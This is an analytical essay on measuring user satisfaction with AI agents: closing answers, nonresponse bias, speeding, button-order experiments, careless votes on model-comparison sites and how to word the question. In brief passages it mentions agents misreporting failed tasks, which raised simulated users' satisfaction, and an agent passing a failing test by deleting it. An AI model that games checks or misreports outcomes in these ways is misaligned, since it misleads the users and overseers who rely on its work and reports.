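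Hosseinkashi and colleagues tested part of this explanation by emailing two versions of the survey, one of which promised anonymity, and found no detectable difference in ratings. Anonymity should reduce fear of retaliation, but a rater can still worry about harming the organiser. Garg and Johari came closer to testing that worry by telling some clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score, and this also changed little. Their ratings were already private, though, so the reassurance may have added little. Neither result suggests that concern for others explains most of the skew, but it could still explain some of it.

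Someone who rates an AI agent has no colleague to protect, but might still be polite to the machine. In a 1994 experiment, people gave a computer tutor 5.6 out of 10 when they rated it on the same computer, and 4.5 when they rated it on an identical one next door. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people instead of 20, and both groups gave 5.7. Heyselaar notes that people today may assume computers are connected, and so may have been polite on both. This is hard to rule out, because both scores are close to the 5.6 that people gave on the tutor's own computer in 1994.

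Chatbots give more social cues than a desktop tutor does. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will apply social rules to them while the technology is still new. But most users don't seem very polite. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of 250,000 conversations and polite in 5.6%. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness declined faster towards AI than towards humans, although human-like avatars slowed the decline.

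Giving instructions is different from giving ratings, but people who don't say "please" to an agent probably won't raise its rating out of politeness. If so, an AI company that removes a follow-up page after low ratings may see its ratings change less than Microsoft's did, because its users were raising their ratings only to avoid the extra effort.

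## How closing answers change the score, and how to detect them

To see what closing answers do to a satisfaction metric, treat the ratings as a mixture of closing answers and considered ones. Suppose users submit N ratings through a prompt with two buttons, "good" and "bad". A share d of the ratings are closing answers. Let s be the share of considered answers that are good, and g the share of closing answers that land on "good". The considered answers then add (1 − d)N × s good ratings to the total, and the closing answers add dN × g. Dividing the sum by N gives the measured score:

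M = (1 − d)s + dg.

The company sees M and wants to know s. Subtracting s from both sides gives the error:

M − s = d(g − s).

Closing answers raise the score if they are "good" more often than considered answers are, and lower it if they are "good" less often. The share of closing answers that are "good", g, may be close to 1 if "good" is the biggest button, or close to 0 if many users press "bad" to protest the pop-up.

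Knowing d isn't enough to recover s. If M is 75% and a fifth of the ratings are closing answers, s could be anywhere from 69% to 94%, depending on g. If half are closing answers, the range widens to 50% to 100%.

### Real improvements look smaller

Suppose a company improves its agent, and the share of considered answers that are good rises from 60% to 70%. Half of all ratings are closing answers, and 90% of those land on "good". The measured score was

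0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75%,

and it becomes

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 80%.

The ten-point improvement shows up as five points. If d and g are the same for both versions, the measured difference is (1 − d) times the real one, whatever the value of g.

Smaller differences are harder to tell from chance. In an A/B test that compares two scores p₁ and p₂, the number of ratings needed for each version is about

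n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. With g at 90%, the same improvement needs these sample sizes:

| Closing answers | Measured scores | Ratings needed per version |
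|---|---|---|
| None | 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 25% | 67.5% and 75% | about 570 |
| 50% | 75% and 80% | about 1,090 |
| 75% | 82.5% and 85% | about 3,410 |

Halving the difference only triples the required sample size here. It would quadruple it if nothing else changed, but scores nearer to 100% vary less by chance. If a company could identify and discard every closing answer, it would need about 700 ratings per version at d = 50% and would keep 350 of them.

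### A worse version can win

Closing answers do more damage when their share differs between the versions. Suppose version B is worse than version A, so that s falls from 60% to 55%. B also finishes its work at moments when users are busier, and the share of closing answers rises from 40% to 60%. With g still at 90%, the scores are

A: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 72%,

B: 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 76%.

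B, the worse version, scores four points higher than A. A much smaller change in d would have hidden the decline, because B's score matches A's once B's closing answers reach 49%.

Collecting more ratings makes this mistake more likely. With about 1,900 ratings per version, the company would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favour of the worse version. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups of users alike but can't make them respond to the prompt in the same way. Before comparing scores, a team should check whether dismissals, ignored prompts and response times differ between the versions. If they do, the score may have changed for reasons unrelated to quality.

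### People who don't answer

A score can also be badly wrong even when everyone who responds answers carefully. Nonresponse bias is the error caused by differences between people who answer and people who don't. In a group of 10,000 users, for example, 80% might be satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied ones answer the prompt, the company receives 80 good ratings and 80 bad ones, for a score of 50%.

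In general, if a share S of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to answer as satisfied ones, the score is

S / (S + k(1 − S)).

Here k is 4. If a redesign lowered k to 2, the score would rise to 67% even if users' satisfaction didn't change. Showing the prompt to ten times as many people would leave the score at 50% and make it look more precise.

In the mixture formula, s is the share of good ratings among people who gave considered answers, so removing every closing answer would not fix this problem. The two errors can also cancel. If unhappy users answer more often and careless users press "good", the score could be about right by accident, and fixing only one error would make the score less accurate.

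Ratings can be much higher when users choose what to rate. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) compares two sets of ratings from the same 2,361 users of Yahoo! Music. When users chose which songs to rate, one star was the most common rating and five stars came second. When they rated ten randomly assigned songs, one star was again the most common, but each higher rating was rarer than the one below it, and very few songs got high ratings. Part of the reason for the difference is that people mostly listen to songs they expect to like, whereas a feedback prompt can appear after sessions picked at random. Thumbs beside a response are closer to the first dataset, since users decide which responses to rate.

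### Plotting response times

The easiest way to detect closing answers is to record how long each person takes to press a button after seeing the prompt, and to plot the times. If many people answer by reflex, the plot may have a narrow peak at about a second, followed by a broader hump from people who stopped to think. The timer should start when the prompt is visible in the active window. Otherwise, if someone returns after an hour away and clicks without reading, the hour will be counted as time spent thinking.

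Survey researchers have long studied very fast answers, which they call speeding. In *Speeding in Web Surveys*, Zhang and Conrad (2014) examined 5,523 members of a Dutch survey panel who answered 54 questions about politics and values. They counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question, a rough estimate of reading speed. On average, people sped on about 15 of the 54 questions. By this rule, the cutoff would be 1.5 seconds for "How did the agent do?" and 1.8 seconds for "How is Claude doing this session?"

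Fast answers aren't necessarily bad, so Zhang and Conrad checked whether people who sped also gave the same answer to every statement in a table (straightlining). People who sped straightlined more often than the others on all eight tables. The gap was largest on a table of eight statements about immigration, some welcoming and some hostile, where 32.4% of the people who sped straightlined, compared with 0.9% of the others. Someone who is neutral about every statement could honestly answer this way, but it is hard to believe that a third of the fast group was neutral about all eight.

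Lowman, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *Response Speed and Response Consistency as Mutually Validating Indicators of Data Quality*, recommend checking online samples for both speed and consistency. They found that, across several questionnaires, people's answers became much less consistent when they took less than one second per item. They also found that careless answers often make survey items look more strongly related than they are. In a feedback prompt with two questions, agreement between the answers is therefore poor evidence of care, because a person can produce perfect agreement by pressing the top option twice.

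How much gets flagged as speeding depends heavily on the cutoff. *Online panels in social science research* applied the one-second rule to a personality questionnaire and flagged 48 of 1,228 people, about 4%. Zhang and Conrad's rule flagged more than a quarter of all answers. The first figure counts people and the second counts answers, but they still show that reporting that a company "removed speeders" means little without the rule it used. Piesch and Keusch (2025) note in *Assessing response quality in surveys* that researchers name and construct such indicators inconsistently.

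None of these cutoffs transfers directly to a pop-up, because they come from surveys in which each question differed from the one before. A user who has seen the same five words fifty times doesn't need to read them again and can give a considered answer in under a second. Closing answers can also be slow. A developer might finish reading the agent's output with the pop-up still open, then press any button to clear it twenty seconds after it appeared. The peak in the plot is therefore a reason to look closer, but its size is only a rough guide to d.

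Another decision is whether to remove single answers or everything from a suspicious person. Zhang and Conrad found that speeding was fairly stable, with 65% of the fastest quarter in the first half of the questionnaire also in the fastest quarter in the second half. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Exploring the Effects of Removing 'Too Fast' Responses and Respondents from Web Surveys*, used nine online surveys and found that individuals' behaviour varied considerably within a survey, so they checked pages as well as people. These findings are compatible, since 35% of Zhang and Conrad's fastest quarter did not stay in it. For a feedback prompt, it makes sense to flag each answer separately and also count how often each user's answers are flagged.

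Removing fast answers also changes which users the score represents. More than 40% of the Dutch panel members aged 18 to 34 were among the fastest quarter in both halves of the questionnaire, compared with less than 5% of those aged 65 or over. A company that drops fast answers will probably drop a larger share of its younger and more experienced users, who may want different things from the product than other users do.

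### Fast answers from people who are sure

Someone may also answer fast because they are sure, which could explain the fast ratings in the meeting survey too. Zhang and Conrad cite work by Fazio and colleagues in which faster answers went with more extreme ratings, as you would expect from people whose attitudes were already formed. They also cite Bassili and Fletcher, who found that people who kept their opinion when they heard a counterargument had answered faster than people who changed it.

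Interviews suggest that both kinds of fast answer are common. In *Burden and Inattentive Responding in a 12-Month Intensive Longitudinal Study*, young adults described how they coped with frequent surveys on their phones. One answered as fast as possible "so it wouldn't annoy me again". Another thought back over the past hour when the notification arrived and had answers ready when the familiar questions appeared, so researchers can't distinguish the two people by response times alone.

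Deleting fast answers to correct a score can distort it, because satisfied users tend to know their answer at once, so the deletion also removes many considered good ratings. Suppose a company collects 1,000 ratings, of which 300 are closing answers, all of them fast and 90% of them good. The other 700 are considered, and 60% of those are good. Of the considered ratings, 200 of the 420 good ones are also fast, compared with only 30 of the 280 bad ones. Deleting every fast answer lowers the share of good ratings from 69% to 47%, which is further from the 60% among considered ratings than the uncorrected score was.

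| Ratings counted | Good | Bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered answers only | 420 | 280 | 60% |
| All ratings | 690 | 310 | 69% |
| Slow answers only | 220 | 250 | 47% |

The unfiltered score is 9 points too high and the filtered one is 13 points too low, so the filter made the estimate worse even though it removed every closing answer. The four-second filter in the meeting survey may have had the same effect to some extent.

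A better use of response times is to check whether fast answers depend on what happened in the session. Suppose the company knows which sessions the agent crashed in. People who answer slowly press "good" after 80% of normal sessions and 20% of crashed ones, a difference of 60 points. For people who answer fast, the figures are 92% and 68%, a difference of 24 points. Closing answers don't depend on the crash, so they shrink the difference in proportion to their share. If a crash also lowers the "good" rate by 60 points among fast considered answers, then 24/60, or 40%, of the fast answers are considered and 60% are closing answers.

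That estimate relies on two assumptions. The first is that people are as likely to give a closing answer after a crash as after a normal session, and that those answers are "good" equally often. This could fail if a crash makes people angry enough to stop and rate properly. The second is that people who answer fast and mean it react to a crash as strongly as people who answer slowly. They may well react more strongly because they are sure, in which case more than 60% of the fast answers are closing answers. The comparison is useful even without an exact figure. If fast answers are just as favourable after a crash as after a normal session, they contain almost no information about crashes, however sure the users felt.

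Evaluators can also compare response times with the difficulty of the judgement, since people who consider their answers take longer over close calls. A session in which the agent fixed one bug and introduced another should therefore take longer to rate than a clear success or failure. If people spend a second and a half on all three, they are probably not considering their answers.

Some survey researchers try to slow people down instead of deleting their answers. Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, tested a message shown to people who answered too fast. Zhang and Conrad report that such messages reduced speeding in a series of experiments and that almost nobody abandoned the survey because of them. I expect this would go badly in a product, where users never agreed to take a survey and the message would be a second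 interruption.

### Looking for runs of identical answers

A user who always presses the same button may not be reading the question. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) lists the longest run of identical answers among the standard measures of carelessness, along with response time and several measures of inconsistency. In a questionnaire, the run is counted across different questions, but a feedback prompt asks only one, so the run has to be counted across the user's sessions.

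A run of identical ratings is more suspicious when that rating is less likely to be accurate each time. If a user is satisfied with 60% of sessions, the chance that ten accurate ratings in a row are all "good" is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the user is satisfied with 95% of sessions, the chance is about 60%, so a run of "good" is weak evidence of closing answers when a product usually works. A long run of the middle option is more suspicious, since few people have twenty exactly average sessions in a row. A long run of the lowest rating from someone who uses the product every day might be a protest against the pop-up.

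A team also needs a rule for when a run is too long. *COVID-Dynamic*, a study that surveyed the same people repeatedly during the pandemic, calculated each person's average run length and compared it with everyone else's. It flagged anyone whose average was above or below the range containing the middle half of people by more than three times that range's width. If the middle half of a product's users had average runs of between 2 and 4 answers, the width would be 2, and the rule would flag averages above 10. The study released the flags with the data and didn't use them to exclude anyone, which is a sensible policy here too. A company can calculate its score with and without the flagged users to see whether any decision depends on them.

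This test misses people who answer rarely and people who press a different button each time. It works best in products where the same users see the prompt dozens of times.

### Randomising the position of the options

The first three tests rely on behaviour that has innocent explanations, so an experiment gives better evidence. Half of the users see "good" on the left and "bad" on the right, the other half see the reverse, and the evaluator compares the two groups' scores. The order should not affect the rating of someone who reads the options, but it will reverse the rating of someone who presses whatever is on the left.

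Suppose that every closing answer lands on the left button. When "good" is on the left, all closing answers count as good, so g is 1. When it is on the right, none do, so g is 0. The two scores are

"good" on the left: M₁ = (1 − d)s + d,

"good" on the right: M₂ = (1 − d)s.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves d, and dividing the second by 1 − d gives s. If the scores are 80% and 30%, then

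d = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.5,

s = 0.30 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Half of the ratings are closing answers, and 60% of the considered ones are good. With 500 ratings in each order, both estimates have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail:

- *All closing answers land on the same position.* If only 70% of them land on the left button and 30% on the right, the scores in this example become 65% and 45%. The calculation then gives a d of 20% when it is really 50%, and an s of 56%. The difference between the scores is best read as a minimum for d.
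- *People who press without thinking choose by position.* Some may look for a green button or a smiling face, or for the word "good", wherever it is. If all of them did, the score would be 80% in both orders, and the test would find no closing answers at all.
- *The order doesn't affect considered answers.* Careful readers may lean a little towards whatever they read first. Regular users may also have learned that "good" is on the left and press it out of habit, meaning what they press. Both would make d look too high.
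- *The same kinds of people answer in both orders.* Random assignment makes the groups alike when the prompt appears, but one order might lead more people to dismiss it. The response and dismissal rates should be similar in both groups.

The third problem is smaller if each user always sees the same order, and smallest among new users, who have no habit yet. Still, randomizing the order every time may be worthwhile in a short experiment, because it makes runs of answers on the same side far more informative. A considered answer is then equally likely to be on the left or the right, however satisfied the person is, so the chance of ten in a row on the left is about one in a thousand. A user who presses the left button ten times in a row almost certainly isn't reading, whereas ten "good" ratings in a row might mean only that the product works. The drawback is that some people who answer honestly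 but press by habit will choose the wrong button during the experiment.

Options with a natural order, such as a five-point scale, can't be shuffled without confusing people, but they can be reversed. *SURVEYMAN* (Tosch and Berger, 2014) describes a survey system that, by default, shuffles unordered options and shows ordered ones either forwards or backwards. The paper points out that someone who always picks the option in the same position then looks like someone who answers at random, so one method can detect both.

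Random order also reduces the error from undetected closing answers. If they depend only on position, half of them will be "good" across the two groups, whatever the layout. The average of 80% and 30% is 55%, which is much closer to the true 60% than the 80% the company would have reported if "good" were always on the left. Real improvements would still look half as large as they are.

### Careless votes on model-comparison sites

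In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment on programmers. Their code editor extension suggests two pieces of code from different models, one above the other. The user presses Tab to insert the top one or Shift+Tab to insert the bottom one, and the software counts the choice as a vote for that model. The order is random, so the top suggestion should win about half the time if everyone compares the two carefully, but it won 86% of the time.

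If every careless vote went to the top suggestion, its share would be (1 − d)/2 + d. This equals 0.86 when d is 0.72, so 72% of the votes would be careless. At that level, a model that careful users preferred 60% of the time would win only 52.8% of the votes, and detecting its advantage would take about thirteen times as many votes as with no careless votes.

The response times suggest that 72% is the wrong figure for reflex clicks. People took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top suggestion, and Chi and colleagues concluded that they weren't pressing Tab automatically. People who chose the bottom one took 9 seconds, and took longer when the two suggestions were more alike, which fits with comparing them. Among those who chose the top one, similarity made no difference to the time taken. The most likely explanation is that many people satisficed, meaning they read the first suggestion,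 found it good enough and inserted it without studying the second. Such a vote is decent evidence that the first suggestion was usable but almost no evidence about which of the two was better, yet the platform records it as a preference.

In the follow-up *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by keeping only the votes for the second suggestion, since people who chose it had probably looked at both. This filter also discards everyone who compared the two carefully and preferred the first, and the remaining cases are probably ones in which the first suggestion was poor enough to make people read on. That seems acceptable for studying why developers prefer one piece of code to another, which was the purpose, but it would be a bad way to measure how often developers are satisfied.

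Position matters much less when people have to explain their choice. In *SocialArena* (2026), which compared role-playing by different models, annotators had to justify every preference. They chose option B 43.63% of the time and option A 39.23%. If the order was random and the remaining votes were ties, the same calculation gives a d of about 5%. The annotators were also reading short texts as their main task, so the requirement to give reasons may explain only part of the smaller effect.

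The best-known comparison site is Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which gives curious visitors a reason to vote without comparing the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, call votes from people with no incentive to judge well "apathetic". To test how much harm such votes could do, they replaced some of 55,000 real votes on 64 models with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

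Random votes change win rates only slightly. They go to each model half of the time, so if 10% of votes are random, a 60% win rate becomes 59%. The models probably changed rank because their neighbours were so close that small random changes could reorder them. The model that rose five places with 10% random votes had fallen two places with 5%, which looks more like noise than a consistent effect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing as few as 0.003% of the votes could change the rankings. Small differences in rank should therefore be ignored when some votes are careless, but large differences should remain. Careless clicks are a bigger problem in a pop-up where most of them land on "good", because these errors all push the score the same way.

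Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many votes on Chatbot Arena are apathetic, and that such votes are hard to tell from honest disagreement. Four committed computer science students agreed very little when the researchers asked them to judge answers to open-ended questions, even with clear criteria and unlimited time. A site that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore lose careful voters too. The researchers suggest looking at each person's votes as a whole, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall.

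*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), written by the site's own researchers, found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which would be unlikely if most of the votes were random. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether voters became less careful over time, using 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. If voters had grown less attentive, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner would have drifted towards one half. From January to August 2024 it stayed at about 66.5%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points for the change over the whole period. A fall of 1.9 points would have required about 12% of the careful votes to become random, so a larger increase in carelessness is unlikely. This test could not detect a high but constant level of carelessness.

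Chen and colleagues also found that voters' standards rose over time, which no test for closing answers would reveal. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month in 2024. Individual voters became harsher, and new voters arrived with higher standards than earlier ones had. The researchers attribute this to people getting used to better AI. In the mixture formula, s can therefore fall even if the product hasn't changed and every answer is considered.

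They removed most of this drift by measuring it on other models that hadn't changed and subtracting it. For the models they checked, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An AI company could do something similar by keeping a small random group of users on an old version and comparing the new version's ratings with that group's from the same week. Comparing the new version's ratings with last year's would make it look worse than it is.

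## Writing the question and the answer options

The wording of a feedback prompt matters most for users who try to answer but can't tell what the company is asking. The designer has to decide which goal the question is about, what the rating refers to, how many options to offer, how to label them, and what to ask next.

The most detailed evidence on these choices in AI products comes from Frik and colleagues. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which had a way to give feedback. They asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to assess three products each against eleven usability criteria. Then they built a clickable prototype and watched 13 eBay users try to report an imagined problem with it, such as a biased or inaccurate answer.

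The study measured usability, meaning whether people could find, understand and finish using the feedback tool. It can't show whether their ratings would have been accurate, because the participants acted out problems they hadn't had. Five of the 13 used eBay's AI features less than once a year, so they were also quite unlike developers who use an agent all day. eBay employed two of the four researchers, funded the two from outside the company and reviewed the manuscript, but the outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests.

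### Which goal to ask about

"How did the agent do?" could mean "Is the task finished?", "Was the agent easy to work with?" or "Are you pleased?" The Canadian government's survey for its websites, described in Canada.ca's *GC Task Success Survey methodology*, has separate questions on satisfaction, ease of use and task completion. The last one reads "Were you able to complete what you came to do?"

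Satisfaction and completion can differ a lot. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users with different personas. When the agent fully completed the task, only 62.7% of these users gave it the top rating of 5, and 25.9% gave it 3 or lower. In a group of 205 failures, satisfaction was higher where the agent had misreported the outcome. Language models played the users, so the percentages may not hold for people, but a person who hasn't checked the work could also be misled by a false report.

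A question about the task has to refer to what the user wanted, which may differ from the literal request. For example, an agent asked to make a failing test pass can do so by deleting the test. The Canadian wording, "what you came to do", deals with this fairly well. Users can't say whether their whole project succeeded ten seconds after the agent stops, so the best goal to ask about is probably the most immediate one that they care about and can already judge.

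### What the rating refers to

People often disagree about what they are rating. Frik and colleagues found that even with simple features that produced a single item, some participants thought the thumbs were about the text or image they had just received, while others thought they were about the whole feature. When a feature returned both text and product listings, some people thought the thumbs covered the listings, some the listings and the text, and some everything the feature did. Putting the thumbs on top of an image made it clearer that they referred to the image, but some participants then didn't notice them.

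A satisfaction metric can change without any change in the product if more users start rating the whole session instead of the latest step. Suppose that 90% of an agent's steps go well but only 60% of its sessions do. If everyone rates the latest step, the score is 90%. If half of the users rate the session instead, it falls to 75%. Moving the prompt from below the response to the corner of the window could easily change how many users rate the session.

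What users should be asked to rate depends on what the company will do with the answer. Ratings of single responses help engineers find bad ones. Ratings of the whole product combine months of experience, so they can't show which change helped. For an agent, it is usually best to ask about the task, because users have goals at that level. Few products do this. Many of those that Frik and colleagues inspected let users rate a single text response, but far fewer let them rate a whole chat.

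The simplest remedy is for the question to name what the user is rating. SAP's *AI User Feedback*, a set of design rules for business apps, tells designers to state which AI experience the user is evaluating. The eBay guidelines advise against internal names and suggest describing what the user was doing, for example "getting price guidance". The evaluators had noticed feedback forms that mentioned "the agent" or "the assistant" in products that used those names nowhere else.

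### How many options

Participants in the eBay tests mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. Thumbs were familiar and quick to use, whereas it seemed unclear what a five-star scale covered, and one participant said it had "too many shades of gray". Thumbs worked less well for serious problems, because some people thought they were only for voting and looked for another way to report a harmful answer or a technical fault.

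One-tap votes also bring in more answers. In 2016, Netflix tested thumbs against its five-star scale with hundreds of thousands of users. Thumbs produced three times as many ratings, according to Samuelson (2017) in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*. Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020), in *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, sorted 2,340 negative Netflix reviews by topic and found 59 about insufficient ways to give feedback, including one that asked for the stars back. This is weak evidence against thumbs, because those 59 make up only about 2.5% of a sample that was entirely negative reviews.

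A five-point answer does carry more information than a thumb, and Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, worked out how much more. They wanted to pick the best few items from a long list, and measured how precisely one rating pins down an item's average appeal. Seeing a customer's exact opinion would count as 1. Using film ratings, they estimated 0.78 for a five-point answer and 0.45 for like or dislike, a ratio of 1.73. The value of a questionnaire per person asked is then

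Q × α × β,

where Q is the number of questions, α is the share of people who complete it, and β is the information in one answer compared with like or dislike. At equal length, five points are better unless they reduce completion by more than 1 − 1/1.73, or about 42%. If five-point questions cut completion to a third, as in Netflix's test, thumbs win easily.

Under this formula, adding questions eventually stops raising a questionnaire's score. In one of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, five questions on a five-point scale score 5 × 0.184 × 1.73 = 1.59 and seven score 7 × 0.130 × 1.73 = 1.57, so the last two questions don't raise the score. The completion rates are assumptions, and a designer should replace them with measured ones.

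This calculation counts every completed answer as sincere, but some people answer a pop-up only to close it. Suppose the finer scale doesn't reduce completion but raises the share of these closing answers from 20% to 40%, because more people give up on deciding. Differences between versions of the product then look a quarter smaller, and detecting them takes about (0.8/0.6)² = 1.78 times as many ratings if nothing else changes. That cancels the whole gain of 1.73, and a company that tracks only its response rate would not notice.

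The Netflix result may not carry over to pop-ups either. Netflix members don't have to press a thumb to clear something off the screen, and they benefit from rating. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* told them that a thumbs-up brings similar suggestions and that a thumbs-down stops the title from being suggested. The additional ratings were therefore probably sincere. In a pop-up, two big buttons also make it easier to answer without thinking, so some of the additional ratings would come from people who only wanted to close it. The case for one-tap votes is strongest when the thumbs sit beside a response and don't interrupt the user.

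More detailed feedback isn't always more useful, even when people give it carefully. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how satisfied people would be with AI-generated images. For the same budget, a model trained on one overall score did better than models trained on scores for separate qualities, such as how distorted or bright the image was. Another AI model had supplied the detailed scores, so human ones might have helped more. Detailed scores did help in a controlled test where the researchers knew which qualities mattered. Asking for detail seems to help when the designer already knows which details matter.

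### What the labels say

The eBay study found entry points labelled "Report", "Downvote" and "How'd we do?", which didn't make clear what the user should rate or report. "Helpful" and "Not helpful" are clearer, but Frik and colleagues warn that such labels can lead people to think about usefulness and overlook problems such as bias. That narrower focus may suit a company that wants to know about user goals, as long as users can report other problems elsewhere.

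Labels also determine where the line between two answers falls. In Hu and colleagues' film data, like-or-dislike ratings carried little information partly because most viewers liked all the films near the top of the list, so "like" couldn't separate them. The same problem arises when nearly all of a coding agent's sessions count as "good". The designer should put the dividing line where sessions differ, for example between work that is finished and work that still needs fixing. Worded options spread out the answers in the meeting survey, and two users are also likely to mean roughly the same thing by a word like "finished".

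The Canadian survey offers "Yes, I think so" and "No, I don't think so". This wording lets people answer without being certain, which matters on a government website where a form may be rejected weeks later, but it also means that the "yes" answers include guesses. A third option, "I started this survey before I finished my visit", is for people who can't know yet, and choosing it ends the survey.

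### Reasons and comments

Engineers can rarely tell from a rating alone what to fix, but many users find it hard to explain what went wrong. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of AI chat tools for *Feedback by Design*. One said they knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it so that the model would understand, and another said it was hard to explain why an answer is wrong. A list of preset reasons helps because users only have to recognise the problem.

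Most participants in the eBay tests liked having presets, and thought eight was a reasonable number. They preferred short ones, such as "Technical problem", to full sentences. The details still caused trouble:

- *Overlap.* Evaluators struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Participants who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", so the researchers recommended merging some of these categories.
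- *Jargon.* Some products listed reasons such as "overactive refusal" or "Being lazy", which make sense mainly to the people who build the model.
- *Multiple choices.* Most participants were unsure whether they could pick more than one reason, or assumed they couldn't. Counts of reasons will then miss people's second problem.
- *"Other".* Several participants wanted this option at the end of the list. Evaluators thought that "Other" without a text box suggested that the company only wanted predictable answers.

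Frik and colleagues recommend listing the most common reasons first. This saves time, but if people pick the first acceptable answer (satisficing), a reason could stay common just because it is at the top. A company that wants to count problems should shuffle the list and keep only "Other" in place.

Most participants also liked having a text box for comments. Some thought it was only for problems missing from the list when it was labeled "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)". The researchers' replacement, "Do you have any additional comments? (Optional)", seems only slightly clearer. "Add details (optional)" might work better.

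The list of reasons also influences what people think they can report. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) argued this about ChatGPT in *Constraining Participation*, after surveying 526 of its users in May 2023. At the time, users could click thumbs up or thumbs down, compare a regenerated answer with the first one, or write a comment in a window with a few checkboxes. In the survey, 76% had used the thumbs, but only 29% had written a comment. Each piece of feedback came from one person and was about one response, and users couldn't discuss it with each other or change it later.

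The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe how the tool worked for their purpose, or report faults. The least common listed motive was raising a social or ethical concern, although OpenAI had publicly asked for feedback on risks and harms. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the interface's design. That is plausible, but they had no second interface to compare it with, and people who use ChatGPT to draft emails may run into more mistakes than ethical problems. The respondents were also early adopters describing their own behaviour. The eBay tests give some support to their explanation, since people with a serious problem sometimes didn't recognise the thumbs as the place to report it.

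How much feedback people write depends on what they get in return. Sharma and colleagues built a chat tool that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, or open a side panel in which the model asked what they meant. The 20 participants gave more and better feedback with it than with ChatGPT. They had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on each writing task, but their comments also improved the text they were working on. People who send a comment to a company after finishing their work don't get that benefit.

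The follow-up should take the same effort after a good rating as after a bad one. SAP's rules let users submit a thumbs-up in one tap, but a thumbs-down can open a form with mandatory fields. A similar imbalance raised the share of top ratings in Microsoft's meeting survey. Frik and colleagues advise making all details optional, because people who think they must explain may leave without voting, and a vote without details is better than nothing. That last claim is true only if the person didn't vote just to close the prompt, but the advice is still right.

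### Rewriting "How did the agent do?"

Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent to fix a failing login test, and the product then shows a pop-up with two buttons. The table shows the pop-up's text rewritten in four steps. The reading times use Zhang and Conrad's 300 milliseconds per word and include the words on the buttons.

| Question | Answers | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent do? | Good / Bad | 2.1 seconds |
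| How did the agent do at fixing the login test? | Good / Bad | 3.6 seconds |
| Your task: "Fix the login test." Is it done? | Yes / No | 3.3 seconds |
| Your task: "Fix the login test." Is it done? | Done / Partly done / Not done | 4.2 seconds |
| Your task: "Fix the login test." Is it done? | Done / Partly done / Not done / Too early to tell | 5.4 seconds |

Naming the task in the question means that everyone rates the same thing. It may also slow habituation a little, because the prompt doesn't look the same every time. But the software has to shorten a long request to a few words, and if it picks the wrong part, the user will be rating something they didn't care about.

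Asking whether the task is done gets users to report on their work rather than give an opinion of the agent, so the agent's politeness, speed and confident summary should affect the answer less. But users may have to run a test to answer accurately, and the company no longer learns whether they enjoyed the session. If it needs to know that too, it can ask a different random group of users about satisfaction, which doesn't lengthen the prompt for anyone.

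"Partly done" gives people an accurate answer when the agent fixed the test but broke something else. If they could only choose "yes" or "no", one person would say yes and another no. However, the middle option also appeals to people who don't want to think about their answer, and the company has to decide how to count it. If 50% of answers are "done", 30% "partly done" and 20% "not done", the success rate is 50%, 65% or 80%, depending on whether a partly finished task counts as nothing, half a success or a full success. Reporting the three shares separately avoids that decision.

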